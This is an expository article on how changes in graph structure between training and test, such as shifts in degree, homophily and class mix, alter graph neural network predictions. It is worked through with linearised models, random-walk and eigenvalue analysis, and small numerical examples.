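# How a change of graph structure between training and test alters the predictions of graph neural networks

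## Graphs, message passing and environments

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, which consists of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Researchers use these networks where the links carry information. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields, including recommendation, fraud detection, traffic, power grids and drug discovery. The model computes its prediction for a node from that node's own data and the data of nearby nodes, so the edges are part of the input. If the edges change after training, the predictions can change too, even though the trained weights and each node's own data stay the same.

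In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. One common benchmark contains computer-science papers from the preprint server arXiv. Each paper has a feature vector, a list of 128 numbers computed by averaging learned representations of the words in its title and abstract. Each paper also has a label, which is one of 40 subject areas. Node classification is the task of predicting the labels of some nodes from the features, the edges and the labels of other nodes.

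For $n$ papers, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins papers $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Summing row $u$ gives the degree $d_u$, the number of neighbours of $u$. The feature vectors are the rows of a second matrix, $X$.

### One layer of message passing

A graph neural network works in layers. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them by a rule that ignores their order (usually a sum or a mean), and uses the result to update its own vector. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, give the general form, which with layers numbered from zero reads

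$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{UPT}\big(h_u^{(k)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_v^{(k)} : v \in N_u\}\big).$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $u$ after $k$ layers, $h_u^{(0)}$ is the node's features, and $N_u$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG combines the neighbours' vectors, and UPT uses the result to update the node's own vector. The network applies the same two functions at every node, so once trained it can run on a graph that was not in its training data. Each layer carries information one hop, or one step along an edge, so $K$ layers let a node draw on nodes up to $K$ hops away.

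The graph convolutional network, or GCN, is among the most widely used architectures. Its layer is a product of matrices:

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(k)}\, W^{(k)}\big).$$

The rows of $H^{(k)}$ are the node vectors, $W^{(k)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. $\hat{A}$ is a normalised version of the adjacency matrix. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, separate where information moves, which $\hat{A}$ fixes, from what moves, which is $H^{(k)}W^{(k)}$. That separation suits the study of changed graphs, because new edges alter $\hat{A}$ and leave every $W^{(k)}$ alone. (Without the $\sigma$ between layers the whole network is linear, and the effect of the new edges becomes something one can calculate.)

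Normalisation takes two steps. The first adds a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own vector when it averages. This raises each degree by one, to $\tilde{d}_u = d_u + 1$. The second step scales the entries. Symmetric normalisation divides the entry for $u$ and $v$ by the square roots of both degrees, and row normalisation divides by the degree of the receiving node only:

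$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{A}^{\text{row}}_{uv} = \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_u},$$

for each edge or self-loop, and zero elsewhere. Either way, the numbers stay in a stable range when layer follows layer. The row-normalised version is a plain average over the node and its neighbours.

Suppose paper $a$ has three neighbours, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the only feature is how often the word "neural" occurs in the abstract.

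| Node | Feature | Degree with self-loop | Symmetric weight | Contribution | Row weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1.0 |
| $c$ | 6 | 9 | 1/6 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| $d$ | 0 | 16 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 2.5 | | 3.0 |

With a single learned weight of 0.5, the new value for $a$ is 1.25 under symmetric normalisation and 1.5 under row normalisation. Both are positive, so $\sigma$ does not change them.

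Deleting the edge between $a$ and $c$ lowers the sum for $a$ from 3 to 2 under row normalisation and from 2.5 to about 1.82 under symmetric normalisation. If the edge stays but seven more papers cite $c$, the row-normalised sum is still 3, because $a$ has the same neighbours as before. The symmetric sum drops to 2.25, because $c$'s degree, counting its self-loop, rises to 16 and its weight shrinks from 1/6 to 1/8. So under symmetric normalisation, an edge that does not touch $a$ can change $a$'s value within a single layer.

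### Environments and structural shift

An environment is a setting, such as a year, a country or a platform, that produces graphs with its own distribution of edges, features and labels. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph models under changed conditions, divides citation networks by publication year or by degree, a network of gamers on the streaming site Twitch by language, and a network of web pages by university. Methods that train on several environments rely on the assumption, stated by Gui and colleagues, that the differences among the training environments resemble the difference between training and test, perhaps in milder form.

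Structural shift is a difference between training and test environments in how nodes are connected. In *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) define it as a difference between the two environments in $P(A, Y)$, the joint distribution of the adjacency matrix $A$ and the labels $Y$. Since $P(A,Y) = P(A \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, the difference can come from either factor. The nodes of a given class may connect differently, which the researchers call conditional structure shift, or the classes may occur in different proportions, which is label shift.

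Label shift alone can change the class mix of a node's neighbours. One synthetic graph in the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues has three equal classes, with an edge probability of 0.02 within a class and 0.005 between classes, so about two thirds of a node's neighbours share its class. If one class grows to half of all nodes, the other two shrink to a quarter each, and both probabilities stay the same, that share rises to 80% for the large class and falls to about 57% for the other two.

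### What can differ between two graphs

The most obvious difference is in degree. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues split a large academic citation graph by country. The graph of US papers has 132,558 nodes and 697,450 entries in its edge list, and the graph of Chinese papers has 101,952 nodes and 285,561 entries. The list counts each edge twice, so a US paper has about 5.3 neighbours on average and a Chinese paper about 2.8. Density, the share of possible node pairs joined by an edge, is related to degree, but the two need not change together.

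Early and late citation graphs differ in several structural ways at once. The same researchers' graph of arXiv papers up to 2007 has 4,980 nodes, and their graph up to 2018 has 120,740. Over those years, the average degree rises from about 1.2 to 5.1, but density falls to less than a fifth of what it was because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of citations.

Homophily, written $h$, is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. It is high in citation graphs where papers mostly cite their own field. Fraud graphs are the standard example of low homophily, because fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover. Bahi notes that averaging over neighbours can then erase the signal the model needs, so thoroughly that a classifier that ignores the edges does better. *Matcha* (2024) treats homophily shift and degree shift separately and grades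 each by the size of the gap, so a change from 0.8 to 0.2 is a larger homophily shift than a change from 0.6 to 0.2. A single value of $h$ doesn't show how homophily varies within a graph, and *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that in real graphs it differs widely from node to node.

With more than two classes, homophily also does not determine which other classes a node's neighbours come from. Two citation networks can have the same $h$ while computer-vision papers cite robotics papers in one and statistics papers in the other. Liu and colleagues (2023) give changing interdisciplinary interests as one reason citation patterns between fields drift over time.

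Their main example of a changed mix of neighbour classes comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where a detector records particles from the collision of interest together with particles from other collisions around it. The number of those other collisions is the pile-up level. The task is to classify each particle as coming from the main collision or from another one, based on the kinds of particle nearby. Suppose a particle has one neighbour from the main collision and two from others. At a high pile-up level, particles from other collisions are so common that even one neighbour from the main collision suggests the particle came from there too. At a low level, two such neighbours out of three are more than expected, so the same neighbourhood can suggest that the particle came from another collision.

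Communities, groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to other nodes, are another source of difference. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) rank the nodes of AmazonPhoto, a graph of products, by PageRank, the share of time that a random walker with occasional restarts spends at each node. The high-ranking nodes sit in the cores of large communities and the low-ranking ones on the periphery. A model that trains on the high-ranking nodes and predicts for the low-ranking ones is tested on nodes with different surroundings, even though both groups belong to the same graph.

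Some of these differences matter more than others to a message-passing layer. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues prove that the vectors of each class keep the same distribution in both graphs after one more layer if the degree distribution and the mix of neighbour classes match for each class. The proof assumes that edges form independently once the labels are fixed, and that the vectors within a class are drawn independently from one distribution, the same in both graphs. Under those assumptions, size has no separate effect. Communities that do not coincide with the classes violate the first assumption, because two neighbours of the same node are then unusually likely to be neighbours of each other.

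### Covariate shift and concept shift

An older classification in machine learning separates covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the dependence of labels on inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. The distinction is fairly clear for a table of independent records, since each record is its own input. On a graph, the input to a node's prediction includes the node's neighbours and their features, and researchers disagree about how to classify a change in edges.

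*Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) classifies structure shift as covariate shift, assuming that labels depend on the whole graph in the same way in both environments. *DeCaf* (2024) classifies a change in the process that generates edges as concept shift, provided the distribution of the hidden variables behind the nodes stays the same. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) includes structural forms of both covariate and concept shift, and counts changes in $P(A \mid Y)$ as concept shift. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) also includes both, listing size and density under covariate shift and connecting homophily with concept shift.

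A small calculation shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose two classes are equally common and a node's own features carry no information about its class. Each node has three neighbours whose labels the model can read, and each neighbour independently shares the node's class with probability $h$. A node with two neighbours of class 1 and one of class 2 then belongs to class 1 with probability $h$.

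If $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, that probability falls from 80% to 20%, but every type of neighbourhood stays exactly as common as before, because exchanging $h$ for $1-h$ only swaps the roles of the two classes. This is pure concept shift. If $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the result is a mixture of concept and covariate shift, because the probability drops to 60% and neighbourhoods with all three neighbours in one class fall from 52% of the total to 28%. Changing the number of neighbours equally for both classes while $h$ stays fixed produces only covariate shift, because it affects only which neighbourhoods occur.

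Covariate shift and concept shift usually occur together in real data, as Bazhenov and colleagues remark. Gui and colleagues tried to construct each kind separately but could build only concept shifts that included some covariate shift. Their method ties the label to an irrelevant feature, which also ties the relevant features to the irrelevant one and so changes the distribution of inputs. Neighbourhoods also overlap, and Bourgerie and colleagues observe that when one well-connected node joins or leaves a network, the edges and features in many neighbourhoods change at once. Naming the quantity that changed, such as degree, homophily or class proportions, is usually more informative than classifying the shift as covariate or concept.

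### The same nodes, new nodes, or another region

How to compare two graph structures depends on whether they have the same nodes. In the simplest setting, only the edges change, as when the same users have different friendships a year later or an experimenter rewires a graph. The rows of the two adjacency matrices $A$ and $A'$ then correspond to the same nodes in the same order. Their difference $A' - A$ has a 1 for every new edge, a −1 for every lost edge, and zeros elsewhere. One can also compare the normalised matrices entry by entry.

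Such a subtraction is impossible when the new graph has new nodes. When Liu and colleagues built their country graphs for the 2024 paper, they kept a citation only if both papers belonged to the same country, so the US and Chinese graphs have no node in common, and their matrices have different numbers of rows. Equal sizes would not help, because row 17 of one matrix has no connection with row 17 of the other, and renumbering the papers would change the result. One can instead compare distributions, such as those of degrees or neighbour classes.

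Training and test nodes can also come from different regions of one graph. Bazhenov and colleagues train on nodes close to a single prominent node and test on distant ones. This split imitates a web crawler that follows links outward from a starting page, or a researcher who finds the users of a social network through the friends of known users. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) illustrates the shift with a graph of three clusters that match three classes, except for a few outliers. The training nodes come from all three clusters and the test nodes from only one. Training and test nodes share a single adjacency matrix, so there is no second matrix to subtract, and the shift lies in which rows supply the training labels.

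One adjacency matrix can be subtracted directly from the other only when the training and test graphs have the same nodes. Growing graphs are an intermediate case. The arXiv graph up to 2016 still contains the papers in the graph up to 2007, so subtraction makes sense for those papers. But in one test, Liu and colleagues train on the graph up to 2007 and measure accuracy on papers from 2014 to 2016, which have no row in the earlier matrix.

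## How a change of edges travels through a linear network

For two graphs with the same nodes, the difference between their normalised adjacency matrices shows which connections changed. It doesn't show how the predictions changed, because the nonlinear functions between layers make the effect of an edge depend on the feature values and weights at every layer. Without these functions, a short exact formula gives the change in outputs from the change in edges.

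### From K layers to one matrix power

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions to test a hypothesis. They suspected that a GCN owes most of its accuracy to the averaging over neighbours, and little to what happens between one averaging step and the next. Two layers without $\sigma$ give

$$H^{(2)} = \hat{A}\big(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\big) W^{(1)} = \hat{A}^2 X\, W^{(0)} W^{(1)}.$$

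The graph multiplies the features from the left and the weights multiply them from the right, so the two never mix. With $K$ layers the output is

$$Z = \hat{A}^K X W, \qquad W = W^{(0)} W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(K-1)}.$$

Training can fit the single matrix $W$ directly. Wu and colleagues call this model Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), and it is the standard linearised GNN. Its only nonlinear step is a final softmax, which turns each node's scores into class probabilities without changing which class comes first. Since $\hat{A}^K X$ contains no weights, one can compute it once before training, and training is then logistic regression on the resulting features.

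The model is linear in the features and in $W$, but it depends on the $K$-th power of $\hat{A}$, so doubling a change in the edges need not double its effect.

A graph of six nodes is enough to follow the whole calculation. Nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ belong to one class and have the feature 1. Nodes $d$, $e$ and $f$ belong to the other and have the feature −1. The training graph consists of two triangles, $abc$ and $def$. Deleting the edges $a$–$c$ and $d$–$f$ and adding $c$–$d$ and $f$–$a$ turns it into the test graph, the ring $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$–$e$–$f$–$a$. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) calls this operation double edge rewiring. It changes no node's degree, so it suits networks in which each node has a fixed capacity and always uses all of it. Here every node keeps two neighbours, three counting itself, so every non-zero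 entry of both normalised matrices is 1/3. Homophily falls from 1 to 2/3.

Training on the triangles produces a weight of 1. On the training graph, each node averages three equal numbers, so the outputs equal the features at every depth. On the ring, node $a$ averages its own feature, 1, with $b$'s 1 and $f$'s −1, which gives 1/3.

| Depth $K$ | $a$, triangles | $a$, ring | $b$, triangles | $b$, ring |
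|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/27 | 1 | 11/27 |

Node $c$ has the same outputs as $a$, and the nodes of the other class have the same outputs with the opposite sign. Node $b$ kept both its neighbours, so its output changes only from the second layer on, because those neighbours have new neighbours. Every output keeps the right sign, so a classifier that divides the classes at zero would still make no mistakes, but its margin is much smaller. At depth 3 the output of $a$ is less than a fifth of what it was before the edges changed, and modest noise in the features could change its sign.

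### The matrix power as a sum over walks

A walk is a sequence of steps along edges that may return to nodes it has already visited. Staying in place on a self-loop also counts as a step. Multiplying out the power gives

$$(\hat{A}^K)_{uv} = \sum_{u = i_0,\, i_1,\, \ldots,\, i_K = v}\ \hat{A}_{i_0 i_1}\hat{A}_{i_1 i_2}\cdots \hat{A}_{i_{K-1} i_K},$$

with one term for every walk of $K$ steps from $u$ to $v$. Under row normalisation, each factor is one divided by the number of options at the current node. The product is then the probability that a random walker who starts at $u$, and chooses each step evenly among the options, takes exactly this walk. The propagated feature of $u$ is therefore the average feature at the end of a random $K$-step walk from $u$.

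In the six-node graphs, a walk has three options at every node, so all walks of the same length are equally likely. On the ring, nine two-step walks start from $a$. Three end at $a$, two at $b$, two at $f$, and one each at $c$ and $e$. Six of the nine end in the class of $a$ and three in the other class, so the output is 6/9 − 3/9 = 1/3. At depth 3, 16 of the 27 walks end in the class of $a$, so the output is 16/27 − 11/27 = 5/27. On the triangles, no walk leaves its class, so the output is 1 at every depth.

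How far a random walk spreads depends heavily on the region of the graph where it starts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, followed walks in a social network from Google Plus. A walk that started in the densely connected core could reach almost the whole graph within a few steps. One that started in a sparse, tree-like part covered a very small fraction of the nodes until, after five steps, it reached the core and suddenly spread. The same number of layers can therefore average over a handful of nodes in one region and nearly the whole graph in another, which matters when training nodes come from the core and test nodes from the sparse parts.

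Xu and colleagues also connect walks with networks that keep their nonlinear functions. They measure one node's influence on another by how much a small change in the first node's features changes the second node's final vector. They prove that, if every path through the network is active with the same probability, the relative influences in a row-normalised GCN equal the random-walk probabilities in expectation. This assumption is a simplification, because real activations depend on the features, but the influence maps they drew for trained GCNs look much like the random-walk maps.

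### The eigenvalue view

An eigenvector of $\hat{A}$ assigns a number to each node in such a way that propagation only rescales the whole assignment. The factor is the eigenvalue. Because the symmetrically normalised $\hat{A}$ is a symmetric matrix, one can write any column of features $x$ as a sum of components along perpendicular eigenvectors $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ of length 1. Each layer multiplies each component by its own eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so after $K$ layers

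$$\hat{A}^K x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i^K\, (q_i^\top x)\, q_i.$$

All eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and 1 is always one of them. Components with an eigenvalue near 1 vary little from neighbour to neighbour and remain after many layers. Components with an eigenvalue near 0 disappear almost at once, and those with a negative eigenvalue change sign at every layer. Wu and colleagues describe the model as a low-pass filter for this reason. They also show that self-loops help by making the components that change sign fade quickly. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, adding self-loops moves the most negative eigenvalue from −1 to about −0.5.

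The matrix of the two triangles has only the eigenvalues 1 and 0, and the features of the six nodes belong entirely to eigenvalue 1. This is why no number of layers alters them. On the ring, the same features are no longer an eigenvector. They split into two parts,

$$(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1) = \tfrac{2}{3}(1, 2, 1, -1, -2, -1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1),$$

with the eigenvalues 2/3 and −1/3. The outputs at depth $K$ follow:

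$$z_a = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^K + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^K, \qquad z_b = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^K - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^K.$$

At depths 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3 and 16/81 − 1/81 = 5/27 for $a$. For $b$ it gives 8/9 + 1/9 = 1, 16/27 − 1/27 = 5/9 and 32/81 + 1/81 = 11/27. All six values match the table. The value for $a$ is the same at depths 1 and 2 because the term that alternates in sign lowers the first value and raises the second. After depth 2, each layer multiplies the outputs by roughly 2/3.

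Comparing the eigenvalues of two graphs is not enough to predict the effect of a shift, because the effect also depends on how the features line up with the eigenvectors, which change as well. If all six nodes had the feature 1, the outputs would be 1 on both graphs at every depth. Nonlinear networks would not tell the two graphs apart either. Chen, Chen and Bruna, in *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs*, mention a hexagon and a pair of triangles as graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a classical procedure for telling graphs apart, cannot distinguish. Message-passing networks of the usual kind cannot distinguish graphs that this test cannot, so any such network, given identical features, would produce the same outputs before and after the rewiring.

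### The exact difference between two powers

Let $\hat{A}$ belong to the training graph, $\hat{A}'$ to the test graph, and let $E = \hat{A}' - \hat{A}$. For two layers, adding and subtracting $\hat{A}'\hat{A}$ gives

$$\hat{A}'^2 - \hat{A}^2 = \hat{A}'(\hat{A}' - \hat{A}) + (\hat{A}' - \hat{A})\hat{A} = \hat{A}'E + E\hat{A}.$$

The same trick peels one layer off any power:

$$\hat{A}'^K - \hat{A}^K = \hat{A}'^{K-1}E + \big(\hat{A}'^{K-1} - \hat{A}^{K-1}\big)\hat{A}.$$

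*On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters* (2019) uses this step in a proof. Repeating it until the bracket is empty leaves

$$\hat{A}'^K - \hat{A}^K = \sum_{r=0}^{K-1} \hat{A}'^{\,r}\, E\, \hat{A}^{K-1-r}.$$

*Spectral Graph Sparsification Preserves Representation Geometry in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves the identity by induction for any two square matrices of equal size. The identity therefore holds for both large and small changes, and for either normalisation.

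In the product $\hat{A}'^{\,r} E \hat{A}^{K-1-r} X$, the matrix next to $X$ acts first, so the features travel $K-1-r$ hops on the old graph, cross one changed connection, and then travel $r$ hops on the new graph. Each layer at which the crossing can happen contributes one term. A lost connection counts negatively and a new one positively.

For the six nodes, the old graph leaves the features unchanged, so each term reduces to $\hat{A}'^{\,r} E x$. Node $a$ loses $c$, which contributed 1/3, and gains $f$, which contributes −1/3, so the immediate effect is −2/3. Node $b$'s connections don't change, so its immediate effect is zero. Each multiplication by $\hat{A}'$ then spreads these effects around the ring.

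| Hops on the new graph after the crossing, $r$ | Effect on $a$ | Effect on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −4/9 |
| 2 | −4/27 | −4/27 |

The change at depth $K$ is the sum of the first $K$ rows. At depth 3, $a$ falls by 22/27, from 1 to 5/27, and $b$ falls by 16/27, from 1 to 11/27.

One can also split $E$ by edge to see what each change contributed. At depth 2, the loss of $a$–$c$ contributes −4/9 to the change at $a$, and the new edge $f$–$a$ contributes −1/3. The loss of $d$–$f$ contributes +1/9, because $f$ no longer averages in $d$'s value of −1 before passing its own value to $a$. The new edge $c$–$d$ contributes nothing at this depth. These shares add up to −2/3. But no share is a property of its edge alone, because $\hat{A}'$ contains all the other changes too.

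A common alternative replaces $\hat{A}'$ by $\hat{A}$ on the left of $E$. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) uses an expansion of this type, in which all hops but one follow the old graph and a remainder, on the order of the change squared, covers the rest. The remainder is negligible for small changes but not in the six-node example, where the first-order formula at depth 2 predicts an output of −1/9 for $a$ instead of the true 1/3. The formula omits the walks that cross two changed connections, which contribute 4/9, and so it puts $a$ in the wrong class.

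The size of each crossing depends on degree. The swap that moved a weight of 1/3 in the small graph would move only 1/100 among nodes with 99 neighbours each. Kenlay and colleagues conclude that these networks tolerate rewiring best between nodes of high degree, and when the changes are spread over the graph. (They reach this through a bound on the norm of the whole sum.)

### Why the structure enters twice

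So far the weight has stayed fixed, but the training graph also helped to determine it. If training minimises the squared error, the best weights have a formula. Gaur and Sharma (2026), in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, use it in place of gradual training. With $H = \hat{A}^K X$ for the propagated features and $Y$ for the labels, both limited to the labelled training nodes,

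$$W = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The predictions on the test graph are $\hat{A}'^K X W$. The new graph appears in $\hat{A}'^K$ and the old graph appears, through $H$, in $W$. A frozen model therefore combines weights suited to one graph with features propagated on another.

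In the six-node example, suppose the labels equal the features, all six nodes are labelled, and $\alpha = 0$. The network has one weight, $w = h^\top y / h^\top h$. Training on the triangles gives $w = 1$ at every depth. Training on the ring would give a larger weight, because the ring shrinks the features and a larger weight partly offsets this.

| Depth | Error on the ring, weight from the triangles | Weight fitted on the ring | Error on the ring with that weight |
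|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 1.36 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 2.30 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 3.32 | 0.140 |

The errors are mean squared errors. At depth 1, most of the error would remain after refitting, because no single weight can correct both the output of 1/3 at $a$ and the output of 1 at $b$. At depths 2 and 3, the outputs are more even, and most of the error comes from a weight that is too small. Refitting the weights can thus remove the part of the loss from a structural shift that comes from a mismatch of scale, but not the part that comes from differences the new edges created within a class.

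In the opposite shift, a three-layer model trained on the ring and run on the triangles outputs 3.32 for every node of the first class, where the label is 1. Its squared error is about 5.4, almost ten times the error in the original direction. With one layer, the opposite shift gives the smaller error, 0.13 against 0.30.

Training can also leave some weights undetermined. For example, a second feature with the values 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 on the six nodes sums to zero in each triangle. A single layer therefore reduces it to zero on the training graph, and its weight has no effect on the training error. On the ring, each layer multiplies the feature by 2/3, so it still reaches the output. A positive $\alpha$ sets the unused weight to exactly zero. Without such a penalty, gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value, which affects the predictions once the edges change.

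The two routes also differ in which predictions they can alter. Gaur and Sharma prove that a change to the graph alters the rows of $\hat{A}^K X$ only within $K$ hops of the affected nodes, so if only the test graph changes, predictions for all other nodes stay the same. A change to the training graph can alter $W$, which is used in every prediction, so deleting a training edge can change predictions even for nodes that no walk of $K$ steps connects to it. Gaur and Sharma use the $K$-hop limit to delete data from a trained model. On the large arXiv citation graph, they recompute only the affected rows and then solve for the new $W$. This gives the same weights as full retraining and is 21 to 45 times as fast.

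### Unequal degrees and changes of density

When degrees change, symmetric normalisation also alters the weights of edges that exist in both graphs. This does not happen between the ring and the triangles, because all their nodes have the same degree. Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* that a single new edge changes two whole rows and two whole columns of the normalised matrix. A walk can therefore pass through a changed entry without using a new or lost edge. With row normalisation, only the rows of the edge's two endpoints change.

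The effect does not build up from layer to layer. If $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees with self-loops, then $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{1/2}\hat{A}^{\text{row}}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$. In a product of $K$ such matrices the inner factors cancel, which leaves

$$(\hat{A}^K)_{uv} = \sqrt{\tilde{d}_u / \tilde{d}_v}\ \big((\hat{A}^{\text{row}})^K\big)_{uv}.$$

Symmetric normalisation multiplies the random-walk probability by a single factor that depends on the degrees of the nodes at the two ends of the walk. Xu and colleagues note that this factor has little effect when the two degrees are close. It does matter for hubs. Suppose a hub has seven neighbours with no other connections, and every node has the feature 1. After one layer, row normalisation outputs 1 at every node, while symmetric normalisation outputs 1.875 at the hub and 0.75 at each neighbour. If the hub grows to 31 such neighbours,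 its output under symmetric normalisation rises to 3.91 and theirs falls to 0.625. The features are still identical, so the outputs change only because the hub's degree has changed.

By contrast, a uniform change of density does not alter the average contribution of a node's neighbours under either normalisation, provided the mix of classes among them stays the same. If every node gets five times as many neighbours, each connection has about a fifth of its former weight. If each triangle in the example were instead a group of ten nodes, all joined to one another, the outputs would still be 1 and −1. Chen and colleagues give the general result that powers of a normalised adjacency matrix cannot separate two graphs of equal size that differ only in degree, if all nodes within each graph have the same degree.

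Adding neighbours makes the self-loop less important, because a node counts itself only once among them. If a node has the feature 1 and its neighbours average 0.5, the row-normalised output is 0.625 with three neighbours and 0.531 with fifteen. Adding neighbours also reduces random variation. When each neighbour independently has the feature 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, the standard deviation of their average is 0.5 with three neighbours and 0.22 with fifteen. The error rate can therefore change even when the averages are stable, because errors also depend on the spread around the average.

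### What a linear model leaves out

Attention is one of several parts of real graph neural networks that have no counterpart in $\hat{A}^K X W$. A graph attention network uses the features of a node and its neighbour to compute how much weight the neighbour gets, so the propagation matrix depends on $X$ and differs from layer to layer. The amount of weight a new edge takes from the existing neighbours then depends on the new neighbour's features. A linear model can have part of this flexibility. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, give every layer separate learned weights for a node's neighbours and for the node itself, so training can in effect select the number of hops, which is fixed in a GCN.

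The linear model also omits gating. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit passes a signal on or blocks it, depending on the sign. New edges can switch units on or off, and the difference-of-powers identity does not account for that. If a ReLU follows the first of two layers on the ring, and both weights equal 1, the negative value of $f$ no longer reaches $a$, and the output of $a$ is 4/9 instead of the linear model's 1/3. The output of $d$ is 1/9 instead of −1/3, which has the wrong sign. Adding a second hidden unit with weight −1, and subtracting its signal from the first unit's in the last layer, restores the linear model's outputs. Whether a trained network behaves more like the single unit or the pair depends on its weights.

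A linear model also cannot count walks by the features of the nodes along them, for example walks that visit only blue nodes. After $K$ hops of linear propagation, a walk's contribution depends on the feature of its last node and the degrees of the nodes along the way, but not on the features of the nodes in between. Chen and colleagues prove that this limit holds even if the model ends with a nonlinear classifier, whereas ordinary message-passing networks can count such walks. In their experiment on the Cora graph, models were trained to count two-step walks that stay on blue nodes. A nonlinear network had a test error of about one millionth of the variance of the labels, while the linear propagation models, which had access to several powers of the adjacency matrix, had errors between 6% and 58% of that variance.

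The same researchers measured how much this limitation matters on real graphs by counting how many kinds of neighbourhood each model can distinguish when the nodes have no features. On Cora, a message-passing network can distinguish 1,589 with two hops, compared with 756 for a linear propagation model. With three hops the counts are 2,301 and 2,158, and with five hops both are 2,365. The gap on Cora is therefore widest at two hops, a common depth in practice, although in theory it grows rapidly with depth.

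Many models avoid some of these losses by putting the nonlinear part after the propagation. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a design in which linear layers propagate the features and a deep ReLU network then processes each node's propagated features separately. The graph structure affects the output only through these features, so the identity gives the exact change in the ReLU network's input, but the change in output depends on the network itself.

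### How closely linear models track nonlinear ones

When Wu and colleagues introduced SGC in 2019, its accuracy was close to that of a GCN on the three standard citation graphs: 81.0% against 81.4% on Cora, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% against 79.0% on Pubmed. It did worse at classifying whole graphs and predicting the properties of molecules. On one quantum-chemistry dataset, its error was three times that of the best nonlinear networks. In *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, Tang and Liu (2023) derived smaller bounds on the gap between training and test error for SGC than for GCN. They assume that the nodes of one unchanged graph are split at random into training and test sets.

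Most of the newer comparisons also use a single graph for training and testing. They show whether the two kinds of model can reach the same accuracy, which is a weaker result than showing that both respond to new edges in the same way.

The early result still holds for homophilous graphs, where neighbours share a class more often than chance would predict. On these graphs, Gaur and Sharma use linear propagation and the least-squares formula, with an optional smoothing step afterwards. On other graphs, linear models stop improving, so they use a method with nonlinear parts. The combined system equals or beats the best plain two-layer network on all nine datasets where they compared the two. It comes within one standard deviation of carefully tuned deep networks on nine of twelve smaller datasets, but remains 7 to 8 points behind on two heterophilous ones, Minesweeper and Roman-empire. Gaur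 and Sharma attribute this gap to depth, because a plain two-layer nonlinear network trails the deep one by nearly the same amount.

The evidence on heterophilous graphs conflicts. *Generalized Linear Graph Representation* (2026) compares SGC with GCN. Banihashem and colleagues compare linear with nonlinear propagation and feed the output of each into the same type of trained classifier. In their model, each node also mixes in its own original features at every step. Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are small graphs of university web pages, and Chameleon and Squirrel are graphs of Wikipedia articles.

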